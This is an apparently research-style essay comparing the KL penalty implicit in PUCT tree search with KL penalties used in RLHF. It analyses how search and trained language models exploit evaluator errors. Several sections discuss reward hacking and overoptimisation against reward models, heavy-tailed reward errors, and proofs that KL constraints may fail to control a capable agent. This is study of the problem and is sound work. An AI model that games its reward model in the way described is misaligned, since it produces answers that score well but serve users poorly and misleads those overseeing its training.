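Suppose an overrated move has a value at least g higher than every other move's. Since α is larger than the overrated move's value, α − Q(a) is more than g for each of the others, and by the closed form their shares add up to less than λ_N/g. A lead of 2λ_N is therefore enough to give the overrated move more than half of the total, however low its prior.

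For the chess position after 800 simulations, 2λ_N is about 0.085, or 4 percentage points of winning chance if draws are ignored. After 80,000 simulations it is under half a point. The value network does not have to be badly wrong for a move with a prior of 0.001 to win by this reckoning. (With the KL divergence in the opposite order, the lead would have to grow as the prior fell.)

Actual visit counts stay much closer to the prior than the exact solution does. In the earlier example, the newcomer with a prior of 0.01 could at best tie with the favourite after 800 simulations, whereas the exact solution would give it 79 per cent with a lead of 0.2. The penalty therefore explains only part of the prior's influence on the search. The rest comes from the newcomer's late first visit and the favourite's head start, both of which matter less in a longer search.

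### Search without a policy is still held near something

UCT, the older rule without a prior, fits the same scheme. Grill and colleagues add a prior to it by changing the bonus to

c √(P(a) log N / (1 + n(a)))

With a uniform prior, this is ordinary UCT apart from a constant factor. Its visit shares track the solution of a problem with a different penalty, 2 − 2 Σ √(P(a) s(a)), which is related to the Hellinger distance. If we ignore the logarithm, the weight on this penalty also falls roughly as 1/√N. Setting the slopes equal, as before, gives shares proportional to P(a)/(α − Q(a))², so a move's share drops faster than under PUCT as its value falls further below the best.

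Replacing the policy network with a uniform prior therefore leaves the penalty in place, but the penalty now pulls the search towards an even spread over all the legal moves. In the three-move example, PUCT with a uniform prior would have an exact solution of 0.22, 0.15 and 0.63 after ten simulations. C gains because the policy network had rated it last. In a position where most legal moves are blunders, the penalty pulls visits towards those blunders.

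This affects how to interpret a test that replaces the prior with a uniform one. The change removes the policy's guidance and also pushes the search towards examining every move. The limit of 2λ_N holds for either prior, so a move that the network overrates by a wide margin can win with or without the policy. The policy's main effect is to determine which moves the search evaluates early enough for such a lead to affect the result.

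Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, runs the argument in the other direction. He starts from a bandit rule that has no prior, finds the penalty it implies, inserts a prior into the penalty, and differentiates to get a new selection rule. Applied to UCB1 this gives the version of UCT above. Applied to UCB-V, a bandit rule that explores an option more if its payoffs vary more, it gives a rule he calls PUCT-V, after one adjustment to match AlphaZero's form. The bonus is

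c₁ σ(a) P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)) + c₂ P(a) log N / (1 + n(a))

where σ(a) is the standard deviation of the evaluations collected through the move. The penalised problem now has two KL terms with separate weights, one of which counts each move in proportion to its σ(a). If the evaluations after a move agree with one another, the search soon stops exploring that move for its own sake and goes by its average.

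Weichart trained programs with 64 simulations per move on Animal Shogi, a small version of shogi. After 100 rounds of training, PUCT-V won 75 per cent of its games against a fixed opponent and PUCT won 55 per cent, averaged over three training runs each. The PUCT-V runs ranged from 60 to 86 per cent, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but even the worst of them scored higher than the best PUCT run. The variance-aware form of UCT won 71 per cent, against 52 for the form without variance. On simplified Atari games, PUCT-V did better than PUCT in two games with random events and about equally well in the deterministic ones.

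He also searched artificial trees with 1,000 simulations each. With a uniform prior, the variance-aware rules lost less than their counterparts, and their advantage grew as the trees became deeper and wider. An informative prior helped every rule that used one, and the variance-aware rules kept their lead. The benefits of the prior and the variance estimates seem to add up, at least when evaluation errors are only unbiased noise, as in these trees. Variance is a poor guide to evaluator exploitation when a value network overrates a whole region by the same amount, because the evaluations there are consistent and the move's value looks well established.

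### Using the exact solution instead of the visits

If the visit counts only approximate a solution that a program can compute directly, the program could use the solution itself. *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) calls this the direct rule and PUCT's step-by-step approach the empirical rule. Grill and colleagues gave three reasons to expect the direct rule to do better when simulations are few. First, visit counts need many simulations to reflect a good move found late. Second, with 5 simulations, each move's share of the visits can only be a multiple of a fifth. Third, the policy network learns nothing useful about moves that the search never tried.

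They tested this with a scaled-down MuZero that could use the exact solution to choose moves in the game, to choose moves inside the tree, and as the target for training the policy. They used the settings that worked best for ordinary MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man.

Over eight training runs in Ms. Pac-Man with 5 simulations per move, the version that used the exact solution in all three places learned faster and ended with much higher scores. From about 24 simulations upwards, the two versions were close. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from the better training target. At 50 simulations, the target made no noticeable difference, and the small remaining gain came from using the exact solution to sample moves inside the tree, where most positions have few visits however long the search is. The full version also outperformed MuZero across six Atari games at 50 simulations.

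The other tests used simulated walking and running robots seen through a camera. Each robot had six controls with five settings each, and the search handled each control separately, so it had 30 options at a time. With 4 simulations, the exact solution was again clearly better. The paper lists final scores for four of these tasks. The exact solution scored 644 against MuZero's 533 in one, and the two were within 2 per cent of each other in the other three.

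These results support the mathematics, since the advantage is largest where visit counts should be the worst approximation of the solution and nearly disappears as simulations increase. They don't show whether the exact solution is safer against a faulty value network. None of the tests involved a board game or an opponent, though Grill and colleagues expected the gains to carry over because AlphaZero searches the same way.

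The exact solution may be less safe than visit counts. In the same chess position, with 800 simulations and every other move worth 0.2, a move with a prior of about 0.007 gets its first visit near the end of the search. Suppose the value network wrongly rates the resulting position at 0.8. With one visit in 800, the move has no chance of being played if the program chooses by visit count. The exact solution gives it a probability of about 93 per cent, because its lead of 0.6 leaves less than λ_N/0.6, or 7 per cent, for all the other moves combined. The exact solution takes up new information quickly, which helps when the information is right, but it lacks the protection that visit counts give against outliers that are wrong. A longer search would usually expose an isolated error, but a program using the exact solution would act on it if the search stopped before then.

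### A tree laid out by the prior

Frankston and Howard's method, RMCTS, uses the exact solution at every position. When a position is assigned N simulations, RMCTS uses one to get the position's prior and value from the network. It divides the other N − 1 among the moves in proportion to their priors, rounding at random, and repeats the process at the positions those moves lead to. Once the tree is complete, RMCTS works back from the ends to the root. At each position, it computes the exact solution from the values below and uses it to average those values, mixing in the network's own estimate with the weight of a single simulation.

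The shape of RMCTS's tree doesn't depend on any evaluation, so the program can send all the positions at one depth to the graphics processor together. AlphaZero's search has to wait for one evaluation before it can choose the next position. For a single position and 2,048 simulations, RMCTS took 14 milliseconds in Othello, compared with 790 for AlphaZero's search. The times were 10 and 730 milliseconds in Dots-and-Boxes, and 15 and 1,100 in Connect-4. In training, both methods can search many games at once, which narrows the gap. With 64 positions at a time, RMCTS was between 3.1 and 7.3 times as fast in Othello, 3.5 to 18 times in Dots-and-Boxes and 1.5 to 5.4 times in Connect-4, and its advantage was largest in the longest searches.

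RMCTS plays slightly worse when both sides run the same number of simulations. In 64 games of Othello with the same network and 256 simulations on both sides, it lost by an average of 4.0 discs. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and took 0.18 seconds per game compared with 2.3. Frankston and Howard report that, across the three games, networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in roughly a third of the time. The paper gives no learning curves, but that speedup is consistent with its Othello timings, where RMCTS with twice the simulations was 2.4 times as fast when searching 64 games together.

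RMCTS follows the prior more literally than PUCT does, which has mixed effects on evaluator exploitation. A high evaluation doesn't attract further simulations, so the search doesn't follow an overrated line into unfamiliar positions, but it doesn't recheck the evaluation either. Unlikely moves also get searched more easily. In a search of 800 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.001 has an 80 per cent chance of receiving one, whereas PUCT in the earlier example would not have tried it until about 27,000 simulations. The exact solution then treats that single evaluation as accurate.

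### Trusting a value according to its visits

Few programs use Grill and colleagues' exact solution today. Oren, de Vries and colleagues attribute this partly to the need to solve for α numerically. They describe how the method in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* replaced the exact solution with a simpler exponential formula, which comes from taking the KL divergence in the opposite order, KL(search‖prior). That formula also treats a value based on one visit the same as one based on hundreds.

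Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, change this by shrinking each move's estimated advantage over the policy's average towards zero before the formula compares the moves. They multiply the advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the uncertainty of the estimate and τ² sets how large real differences between moves tend to be. In tree search they take σ² to be inversely proportional to the move's visits, so a surprising evaluation from a single visit has little effect. Smith and Winkler proposed much the same remedy for the optimizer's curse.

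In 9×9 Go, with five training runs for each version, the change added 108 Elo to a program that otherwise used the Gumbel method. The gain was 277 Elo when both programs also had a network output that estimated the value of each move separately. That output weakened the original program, as would be expected if it acted on errors in the extra estimates, though the drop could have other causes. With the networks held fixed, the new version with this output was stronger than every PUCT and Gumbel variant tested in 9×9 Go and chess, at each search length. The derivation assumes that the errors are independent and average to zero. If the value network overrates an entire type of position, more visits make the estimate look more certain, and the formula gives it more weight.

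## How PUCT's penalty differs from the KL penalty in language-model training

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Like a value network, a reward model makes errors, so the language model can learn to write bad answers that score well. Researchers call this form of evaluator exploitation "reward hacking" or "overoptimisation".

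The usual safeguard is a KL penalty that holds the language model near a reference policy, normally the same model as it was before RLHF began. Training then maximises

average reward − β KL(new‖reference)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that does best under this objective:

new(x) = reference(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

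Here x is a complete answer, r(x) is its reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also note that without a penalty the best policy would write only the highest-scoring answer. They count that as a failure even if the reward is perfect, because a language model should produce varied text. A chess program playing to win doesn't need variety, so PUCT's penalty matters only as protection against wrong scores.

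PUCT's penalty differs from this one on four points.

| | PUCT search | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the KL | KL(prior‖search) | KL(new‖reference) |
| Strength | Fades as the search gets longer | Fixed, or adjusted to keep the KL near a target |
| What it covers | One position at a time | The whole answer |
| Anchor | The policy network, retrained after every round | The reference policy, usually frozen |

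### The order of the KL

Suppose a position has two equally good moves, with priors of 0.9999 and 0.0001, but the value network overrates the unlikely one by 0.2. Assume for now that the search has both value estimates from the start, so that only the penalty holds it back from the unlikely move.

The cost of moving half the visits to the unlikely move depends on the order. In nats, the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural ones, the two costs are

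KL(prior‖search) = 0.9999 log(0.9999/0.5) + 0.0001 log(0.0001/0.5) ≈ 0.69

KL(search‖prior) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9999) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.0001) ≈ 3.91

If the prior gives the favourite move 0.9999 and an unlikely move 0.0001, and the search gives each 0.5, KL(prior‖search) is about 0.69. This is an average under the prior, so the unlikely move has a weight of only 0.0001, and nearly all of the 0.69 comes from halving the favourite's share. KL(search‖prior) is an average under the search's shares, so the unlikely move's rise from 0.0001 to 0.5 has a weight of 0.5.

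Suppose either penalty has weight 1.25/√N, which is close to λ_N when there are only two moves. With PUCT's order, the unlikely move reaches half the visits when the weight falls to 0.1, after about 156 simulations. With the other order, the solution is the prior times exp(value/weight), so exp(0.2/weight) has to offset the 9,999-to-1 ratio between the priors. This requires a weight of about 0.022, which takes about 3,300 simulations. The difference between the two solutions is large for moves with very low priors, although *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* calls them slightly different.

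The PUCT formula itself gives the same figure of 156. The search returns to the favourite whenever the favourite's bonus, about 1.25√N/(1 + n), exceeds 0.2. The favourite therefore collects about 6.25√N visits. The unlikely move gets the rest, and its own prior hardly affects the result.

A real search doesn't have the value network's estimate for a move until it first visits that move. The table also shows the wait for that first visit, calculated with the simple formula from earlier and a default value 0.2 below the favourite's. The other columns assume, as before, that the search has the values from the start.

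| Prior of the overrated move | Simulations before its first visit under PUCT | Simulations to reach half the visits, KL(prior‖search) | Simulations to reach half the visits, KL(search‖prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 256 | 150 | 825 |
| 0.0001 | 2,560,000 | 156 | 3,300 |
| 0.000001 | 25,600,000,000 | 156 | 7,500 |

PUCT thus delays the discovery of an unlikely move far more than it restrains the search afterwards. By the time the search first tries the move with a prior of 0.0001, the penalty's weight has fallen below 0.001, and the exact solution immediately gives the move more than 99 per cent of the probability. After that, only the favourite's lead in visits holds the move back.

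*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a matching result for language models that choose among several strategies for solving a problem. With KL(reference‖new), the top-scoring strategy gets a probability of at least 1 − ε once its lead in reward reaches β/ε, however rare the strategy was in the reference. For a probability of one half, the required lead is 2β, which corresponds to the lead of 2λ_N in the previous section. The paper treats this as a defect, because the penalty then can't stop a model from collapsing onto one strategy.

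KL(prior‖search) does more to keep the search visiting the favourite. After 80,000 simulations in the example, the favourite still gets about 2 per cent of the visits, while KL(search‖prior) would leave it almost none. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the same contrast in language models, where KL(reference‖new) penalises the new model for neglecting text the reference would write, and KL(new‖reference) penalises it for writing text the reference would not. In the paper's test of a small model on mathematics, KL(new‖reference) worked better, probably because KL(reference‖new) kept the model's choices too random.

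Some language-model training implicitly uses PUCT's order. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, estimates the KL from the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generates. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, explain that this estimator gives the right average value for KL(new‖reference), but its gradient is that of KL(reference‖new). Training follows the gradient, so the penalty in effect has the same order as PUCT's.

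### A fading penalty and a fixed one

If β stays at 0.05 and the order is KL(new‖reference), an option with a reference probability of 0.0001 and an unearned lead of 0.2 ends up with a probability of about 0.5 per cent. More training doesn't change that. PUCT's weight passes through 0.05 after 625 simulations, when the exact solution gives the same move 75 per cent if the search knows its value, and the share keeps growing. (piKL, a search method covered in the next section, puts KL(search‖policy) with a fixed weight into game search.)

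Reducing the penalty over time makes sense if the evaluations also improve. A longer game search averages over more positions, looks further ahead and sometimes reaches the end of the game, where the rules give the true result. In RLHF the reward model normally stays the same while the language model trains against it, so further optimisation provides no new evidence that a high score is deserved. Relying more on the values over time is therefore better justified in PUCT, but only for errors that further search corrects. The penalty's weight still shrinks when the value network misjudges a whole type of position, which further search may not correct.

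How quickly the prior's penalty fades as visits accumulate can matter more than the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* uses the same exponential formula as RLHF, but multiplies each value by 50 plus the visit count of the most visited move. A lead of 0.2 on its value scale therefore adds at least 10 to the log odds. This lead outweighs even a prior of 0.0001 against a single favourite from the start, because such a prior subtracts only 9.2. Like PUCT, this method restrains unlikely moves mainly by keeping them out of the search, which it does by sampling a short list of moves at the root.

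### One position or the whole answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so the KL for the whole answer is the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over the answers the new model writes. Always picking a token with a reference probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 nats to the KL, and so does always picking two tokens in a row with reference probabilities of 0.01 each.

PUCT treats these two cases differently. By the earlier arithmetic, the search needs 2.56 million simulations to reach the single move. It needs a little over 500 to reach the two-move plan if the first move looks good at once, and roughly 17 million if that move is a sacrifice. A penalty on the whole answer depends only on how unlikely the plan is, while PUCT's delay also depends on how the same value network rates the position halfway through, and that rating may be wrong.

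PUCT also doesn't subtract the penalty from the values it passes up the tree. If the search strays far from the prior ten moves ahead, only the resulting evaluations reach the root. *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2020) presents searches that include a penalty in the backup step. One version uses a penalty based on relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence. In such a search, straying from the policy deep in the tree lowers the values above it.

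Some RLHF penalties don't count the whole answer either. GRPO penalises the KL at each token separately, so the update for one token ignores any divergence that the token causes later. Zhang and Ba recommend this for reasoning tasks, where answers are long and rewards are reliable. Their argument is much weaker when the evaluator is unreliable.

Another approach penalises unfamiliar states instead of unlikely actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares how often the new policy and a base policy reach each state, using the chi-squared divergence. This grows much faster than KL when a rare event becomes common, and is about 2,500 in the two-move example when the unlikely move gets half the visits. Across several test environments known for reward hacking, penalties on states gave better results on the true objective than penalties on actions. In some of those environments, an action penalty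 was hard to tune so that it prevented hacking but still let the policy improve. PUCT has the weakness this method addresses, because it ignores how unfamiliar a position is.

### A moving anchor

In AlphaZero, the prior changes after every round because the policy network learns to copy the searches, so small departures from the prior can add up. The two-move example shows this with the stricter order, KL(search‖prior), and a weight of 0.044, as after 800 simulations. If the search has the values of both moves and the policy copies its result perfectly, the overrated move's probability rises from 0.01 per cent to 0.9 per cent in the first round, 46 per cent in the second and 99 per cent in the third.

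In general, k rounds of this kind with unchanged values give the same result as one round with the penalty divided by k. Resetting the reference can still help in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested resets on language models, tuning the strength of each method separately, and found that they sometimes worked better than an ordinary KL penalty. Resets did best with the strongest reward model. With weaker ones, a penalty on the training gradients protected against reward hacking better than either resets or the KL penalty.

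The example leaves out that AlphaZero retrains both the policy that anchors its search and the value network that evaluates positions. PUCT would not have found the overrated move in 800 simulations, so the policy would have learned to give it an even lower prior. If noise had brought the move up often enough for the program to play it, the value network would have learned from the results of those games, which are determined by the rules, that the move was no better than the favourite. Errors about positions that the training games never reach are not corrected in this way.

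Some language-model developers now update the reference model during training too. Zhang and Ba replace the frozen reference with a running average of the model's recent weights. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a small model scored 53.9 per cent with their method and 50.8 per cent with GRPO, though their method also changed how training estimates the KL. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to expect gains from updating the reference. A penalty towards a fixed reference has to be weak to leave room for improvement, but a weak penalty lets the model lose good answers that the base model could have found. The paper proves that resetting the reference to the latest policy preserves those answers and still allows the model to reach the optimum, provided each stage of training is accurate enough.

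Reaching the optimum is desirable only if the reward is right. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF, training the reward model on new comparisons each time. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Starting every round from the original base policy was most robust, although it left less room to improve. This result supports using a fixed anchor when the evaluator stays imperfect. AlphaZero continues from its latest network, so it depends more on the value network improving.

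### How well a fixed penalty protects against a faulty reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can move from its starting point before optimising against a faulty reward model makes its outputs worse. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons it had labelled. Then they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the small and large ones.

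The true score rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the true score was close to d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of KL(new‖initial) and a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A larger language model didn't overoptimise more. The true score peaked at almost the same KL with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion.

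Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the model stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but its true score at any given KL distance stayed the same. They compare the effect to stopping training early, which can avoid the decline in true score, and warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The PUCT counterpart of stopping early would be a shorter search, which has a stronger penalty. But longer searches usually make a game-playing program stronger because they also collect more evidence, so the rise and fall in RLHF doesn't predict a similar curve for search. A KL value that is safe in RLHF can't be assumed safe for search either. Even within these experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection for a similar gain, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to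 compare optimisation across methods.

The training algorithm, PPO, contains an implicit penalty that is closer to PUCT's. It penalises KL(old‖new), where "old" is a recent version of the policy, so the KL terms are in the same order as in PUCT and the reference policy changes during training. Gao and colleagues found less overoptimisation with this penalty than with an explicit KL penalty towards the initial policy, but did not know why. PPO's penalty mainly limits how fast the policy changes, so this is only a weak hint that PUCT's form of penalty is safer.

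The decline in the true score is itself informative. If the reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise and true quality were normal as well, each extra point of predicted score would still bring some true gain, in the proportion

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the errors)

This is the same shrinkage that Oren, Vadocz and colleagues apply to the values of moves. The gain would be disappointing, but selection would never do worse than the starting policy. Since the true score fell, the errors must have been more harmful, concentrated among the answers that optimisation favours. The same question arises for a value network, where noise of equal size everywhere does much less damage than large errors where a search looks for high values.

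The useful KL budget grows with the amount of data, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that with M comparisons, the gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL budget. A budget well above log M risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the useful budget and raises the attainable gain by about 40 per cent.

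PUCT has no such adjustment. The weight of its penalty depends on the number of simulations and legal moves, but not on how much data the value network has learned from, so the penalty relaxes at the same rate early in training as it does after training ends.

### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that an answer from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t³. A new policy could raise the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. If all those answers become more likely by the same factor, this adds about 1.5 to the average reward and 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the chance of scoring above a million to one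 in a million in the same way adds about as much reward but only 0.00003 nats. The reward gained per nat has no limit, and if the high scores are errors, none of the gain reflects better answers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

They tested two open reward models and found no clear sign of such tails. One model's scores looked roughly normal on random text. The other's looked roughly normal on text from a language model but were ambiguous on random text. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Writing the highest-scoring one 1 per cent of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search every sequence, so more problematic ones may exist.

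This failure does not carry over to board games, because Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents it, and AlphaZero's values lie between -1 and 1. Moving a thousandth of the visits to an overrated move can change the average value by at most 0.002. But the search can still exploit smaller evaluator errors. If two moves are close in value, an error of 0.2 is enough to make it pick the wrong one.

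The other half of the theory, which is more relevant here, covers errors that have light tails and are independent of true quality. Relaxing the KL penalty then lets true quality grow without limit, as long as it has no upper bound. This result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues describe errors that average zero at every level of quality but occur only on middling answers, so selecting hard for reward picks middling answers with large positive errors and misses the really good ones. They suspect that some such dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF. A value network that is accurate on familiar positions and erratic on strange ones also has errors that depend on where the search goes. If the prior really is low on moves that lead to strange positions, it could protect the search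 from those errors.

### Errors that the anchor does not rule out

A penalty towards a reference can't correct for reward errors between outputs that the reference makes equally likely. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that the ratio of two such outputs' probabilities in the KL-penalised solution depends only on the difference in their rewards, errors included. Similarly, in PUCT, two moves with equal priors get visits in inverse proportion to α − Q(a), so the more overrated move gets more visits. The prior can protect only against moves to which the policy network gives a low probability.

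Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that if the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted agent would do, a KL constraint towards it may fail to control a sufficiently advanced agent. The predictor must give some probability to actions the trusted agent would never take, unless its data have ruled them out, and a capable agent can exploit this. Experiments with a language model gave some evidence that the problem matters in practice, though current systems were too weak to show it in full. The paper proposes instead limiting an agent to actions the trusted agent might actually take.

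AlphaZero's policy network is not a Bayesian predictor, so the proof does not apply to it. A similar difficulty still arises in unfamiliar positions, where the network gives some moves a substantial prior that no training game supports.

### Capping the change instead of penalising it

Best-of-n sampling stays near a base policy without any training. It draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The resulting KL(new‖base) is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. It is less if the same answer can come up more than once, and zero if the base policy always gives the same answer. This bound is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

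Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n also overoptimises. The true score follows d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, so it peaks and then falls back to its starting level at four times the peak's KL. But however high an answer scores, best-of-n can make it at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy. Sampled MuZero has a similar limit away from the root, where it draws K times from the policy and a move with prior p enters the search with probability at most Kp.

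Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the quantilizer around such a cap. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so if some actions do harm that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that such a cap still works with heavy-tailed errors, where a KL penalty fails.

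In the two-move example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play the move with a prior of 0.0001 at most 1 per cent of the time. PUCT has no such cap, and after the move's first visit its share of visits can rise to 5,000 times its prior or more. The cap would be less useful over a whole game. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the factor of 100 allowed per move compounds over 40 moves into a limit too large to guarantee anything.

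## Search held near human play in chess, Go and Diplomacy

A search with a fixed number of simulations should, by the arithmetic above, move further from its prior as c falls. Jacob, Wu and colleagues measured this in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, using policy networks trained on human games. They wanted programs that play well and like people. A network that copies human moves without searching tends to be weaker than the players it copies, while a program trained by self-play is strong but often makes moves that people can't understand. They therefore used the human-trained policy as the prior and chose c to keep the search close to it.

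### Fifty simulations with a human prior

The chess experiments used Maia, a family of networks that predict the moves of players at a given rating on the website Lichess. The strongest one tested, Maia1900, was trained on about 10 million games between players rated 1900 to 1999. The Go experiments used a network trained on about 73,000 professional games. Each network also had a value output, which the search used to evaluate positions, so the evaluations were learned from human games too. The search ran 50 simulations per move.

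In the table, agreement is how often the program's top move matched the human's move. The win columns give results against the same network playing without search, counting each draw as half a win. The penalty weight is λ_N from the derivation above, without the imaginary visits.

| c | Penalty weight | Chess agreement (%) | Chess wins (%) | Go agreement (%) | Go wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
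| No search | | 53.2 | | 57.8 | |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6 | 72.2 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 80.5 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3 | 88.0 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8 | 92.2 | 58.1 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4 | 94.4 | 57.1 | 96.4 |

At c = 1, the search won more than 90 per cent of games in both chess and Go and still predicted human moves better than the network alone. Search can change the agreement with human moves only in positions where it selects a different move from the network. Agreement rose at c = 2 because people played the search's move more often than the network's in those positions, and it fell at c = 0.5 because they played the network's move more often.

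The gain was larger in slower games. For Maia1900, search with the best c added 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes a side plus 15 seconds per move, though the second figure has a standard error of about half a point. Jacob and colleagues suggest that people plan more when they have time, so a model that also looks ahead predicts them better.

In the paper's main text, the penalty weight is proportional to c√N, which would hold a longer search closer to the prior. But in both Grill and colleagues' result and the paper's appendix, the weight shrinks as the search gets longer. The error doesn't affect the comparison, because every search had the same length, but anyone reusing the settings for a longer search would need a larger c to stay as close to human play.

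### What the win rates leave open

Playing strength rose at every step as c fell, so moderate departures from the prior improved play, and even the largest tested did no visible harm. These results don't show whether the search exploited errors in the value network, because the opponent was the bare network, and a search could choose some overrated moves and still beat it nearly every time. Nobody compared the estimated values of the chosen moves with how good those moves turned out to be.

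The fall in agreement at c = 0.5 isn't a sign of exploitation either, because good moves can differ from human ones. When Jacob and colleagues tested versions of KataGo trained by self-play, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman, their moves matched professionals' moves only 35 to 43 per cent of the time.

The experiment also left the prior in control of which moves the search tried. Lowering c makes the search follow its evaluations more closely among the moves it has tried, but slower to try others. Suppose the favourite has a prior of 0.8 and the default value of an untried move is 0.2 below the favourite's. By the earlier formula, 50 simulations then reach moves with priors above about 0.02 at c = 10, but only those above about 0.07 at c = 0.5. Even at the lowest c, the search therefore chose among moves that were fairly likely under the human policy.

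Part of the benefit at c = 10 probably came from this restriction rather than from the evaluations. Both sides picked moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the bare network sometimes played a move with a tiny prior, while the search gave such moves no visits and could not play them. When both sides used a temperature of 0.3, which makes unlikely moves much rarer, the win rate in chess fell from 72 to 62 per cent at c = 10 but hardly changed at c = 1.

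### An explicit penalty in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. All of them write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they cooperate only through their moves. AlphaZero's search assumes that players move in turn and see everything, so Jacob and colleagues designed a different method, piKL-hedge. Each player in the search maximises

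average value − λ KL(search‖anchor)

where the anchor is a policy network trained on human games. This is the opposite order from PUCT's, and λ stays fixed however long the search runs.

On each turn, the program samples up to 30 likely actions for every player from the human-trained policy. An action consists of one order for each of the player's units. The search then runs 512 rounds. In each round, every player draws an action from its current policy, and a value network trained on human games estimates how well each alternative would have done against the others' choices. Actions that have done well on average become more likely. After many rounds, a player's policy is close to the exponential solution given earlier for RLHF. Here the anchor is the reference, λ replaces β, and an action's reward is its average value against the other players' choices so far. The program draws its move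 from the average of its policies over all the rounds.

Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 100 per cent, and seven equally good players average 14.3 per cent. The second column below shows how much higher one move's value must be than another's to make up for an anchor probability 100 times smaller. The third shows the score of one piKL player against six copies of the anchor, and the last shows its score in a mixed pool of eight programs.

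| λ | Lead needed | Against six anchors (%) | In the mixed pool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 21.1 | 15.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0046 | 52.7 | 32.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00046 | 49.7 | 31.8 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000046 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| No penalty | 0 | 46.5 | 31.7 |

With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the anchor and played better. With λ = 0.001, it played better than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6 per cent better. The standard errors are about 1.7 points in the third column and 0.7 in the last, so the advantage in play over search without a penalty is fairly clear against the six anchors but uncertain in the pool.

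In Diplomacy, unlike in the chess and Go tests, some penalty did better than almost none. The penalty may have protected the search from errors in the value network, which had learned from human games and may be less reliable elsewhere. But the search also applies the penalty to all seven players, which makes the program's predictions of its human-like opponents more accurate. Jacob and colleagues favour this second kind of explanation. Separating the two would require one version that penalises only the program's own policy and another that penalises only its model of the other players. Even the version with no penalty was heavily restricted, because it drew its 30 candidate actions from the human policy.

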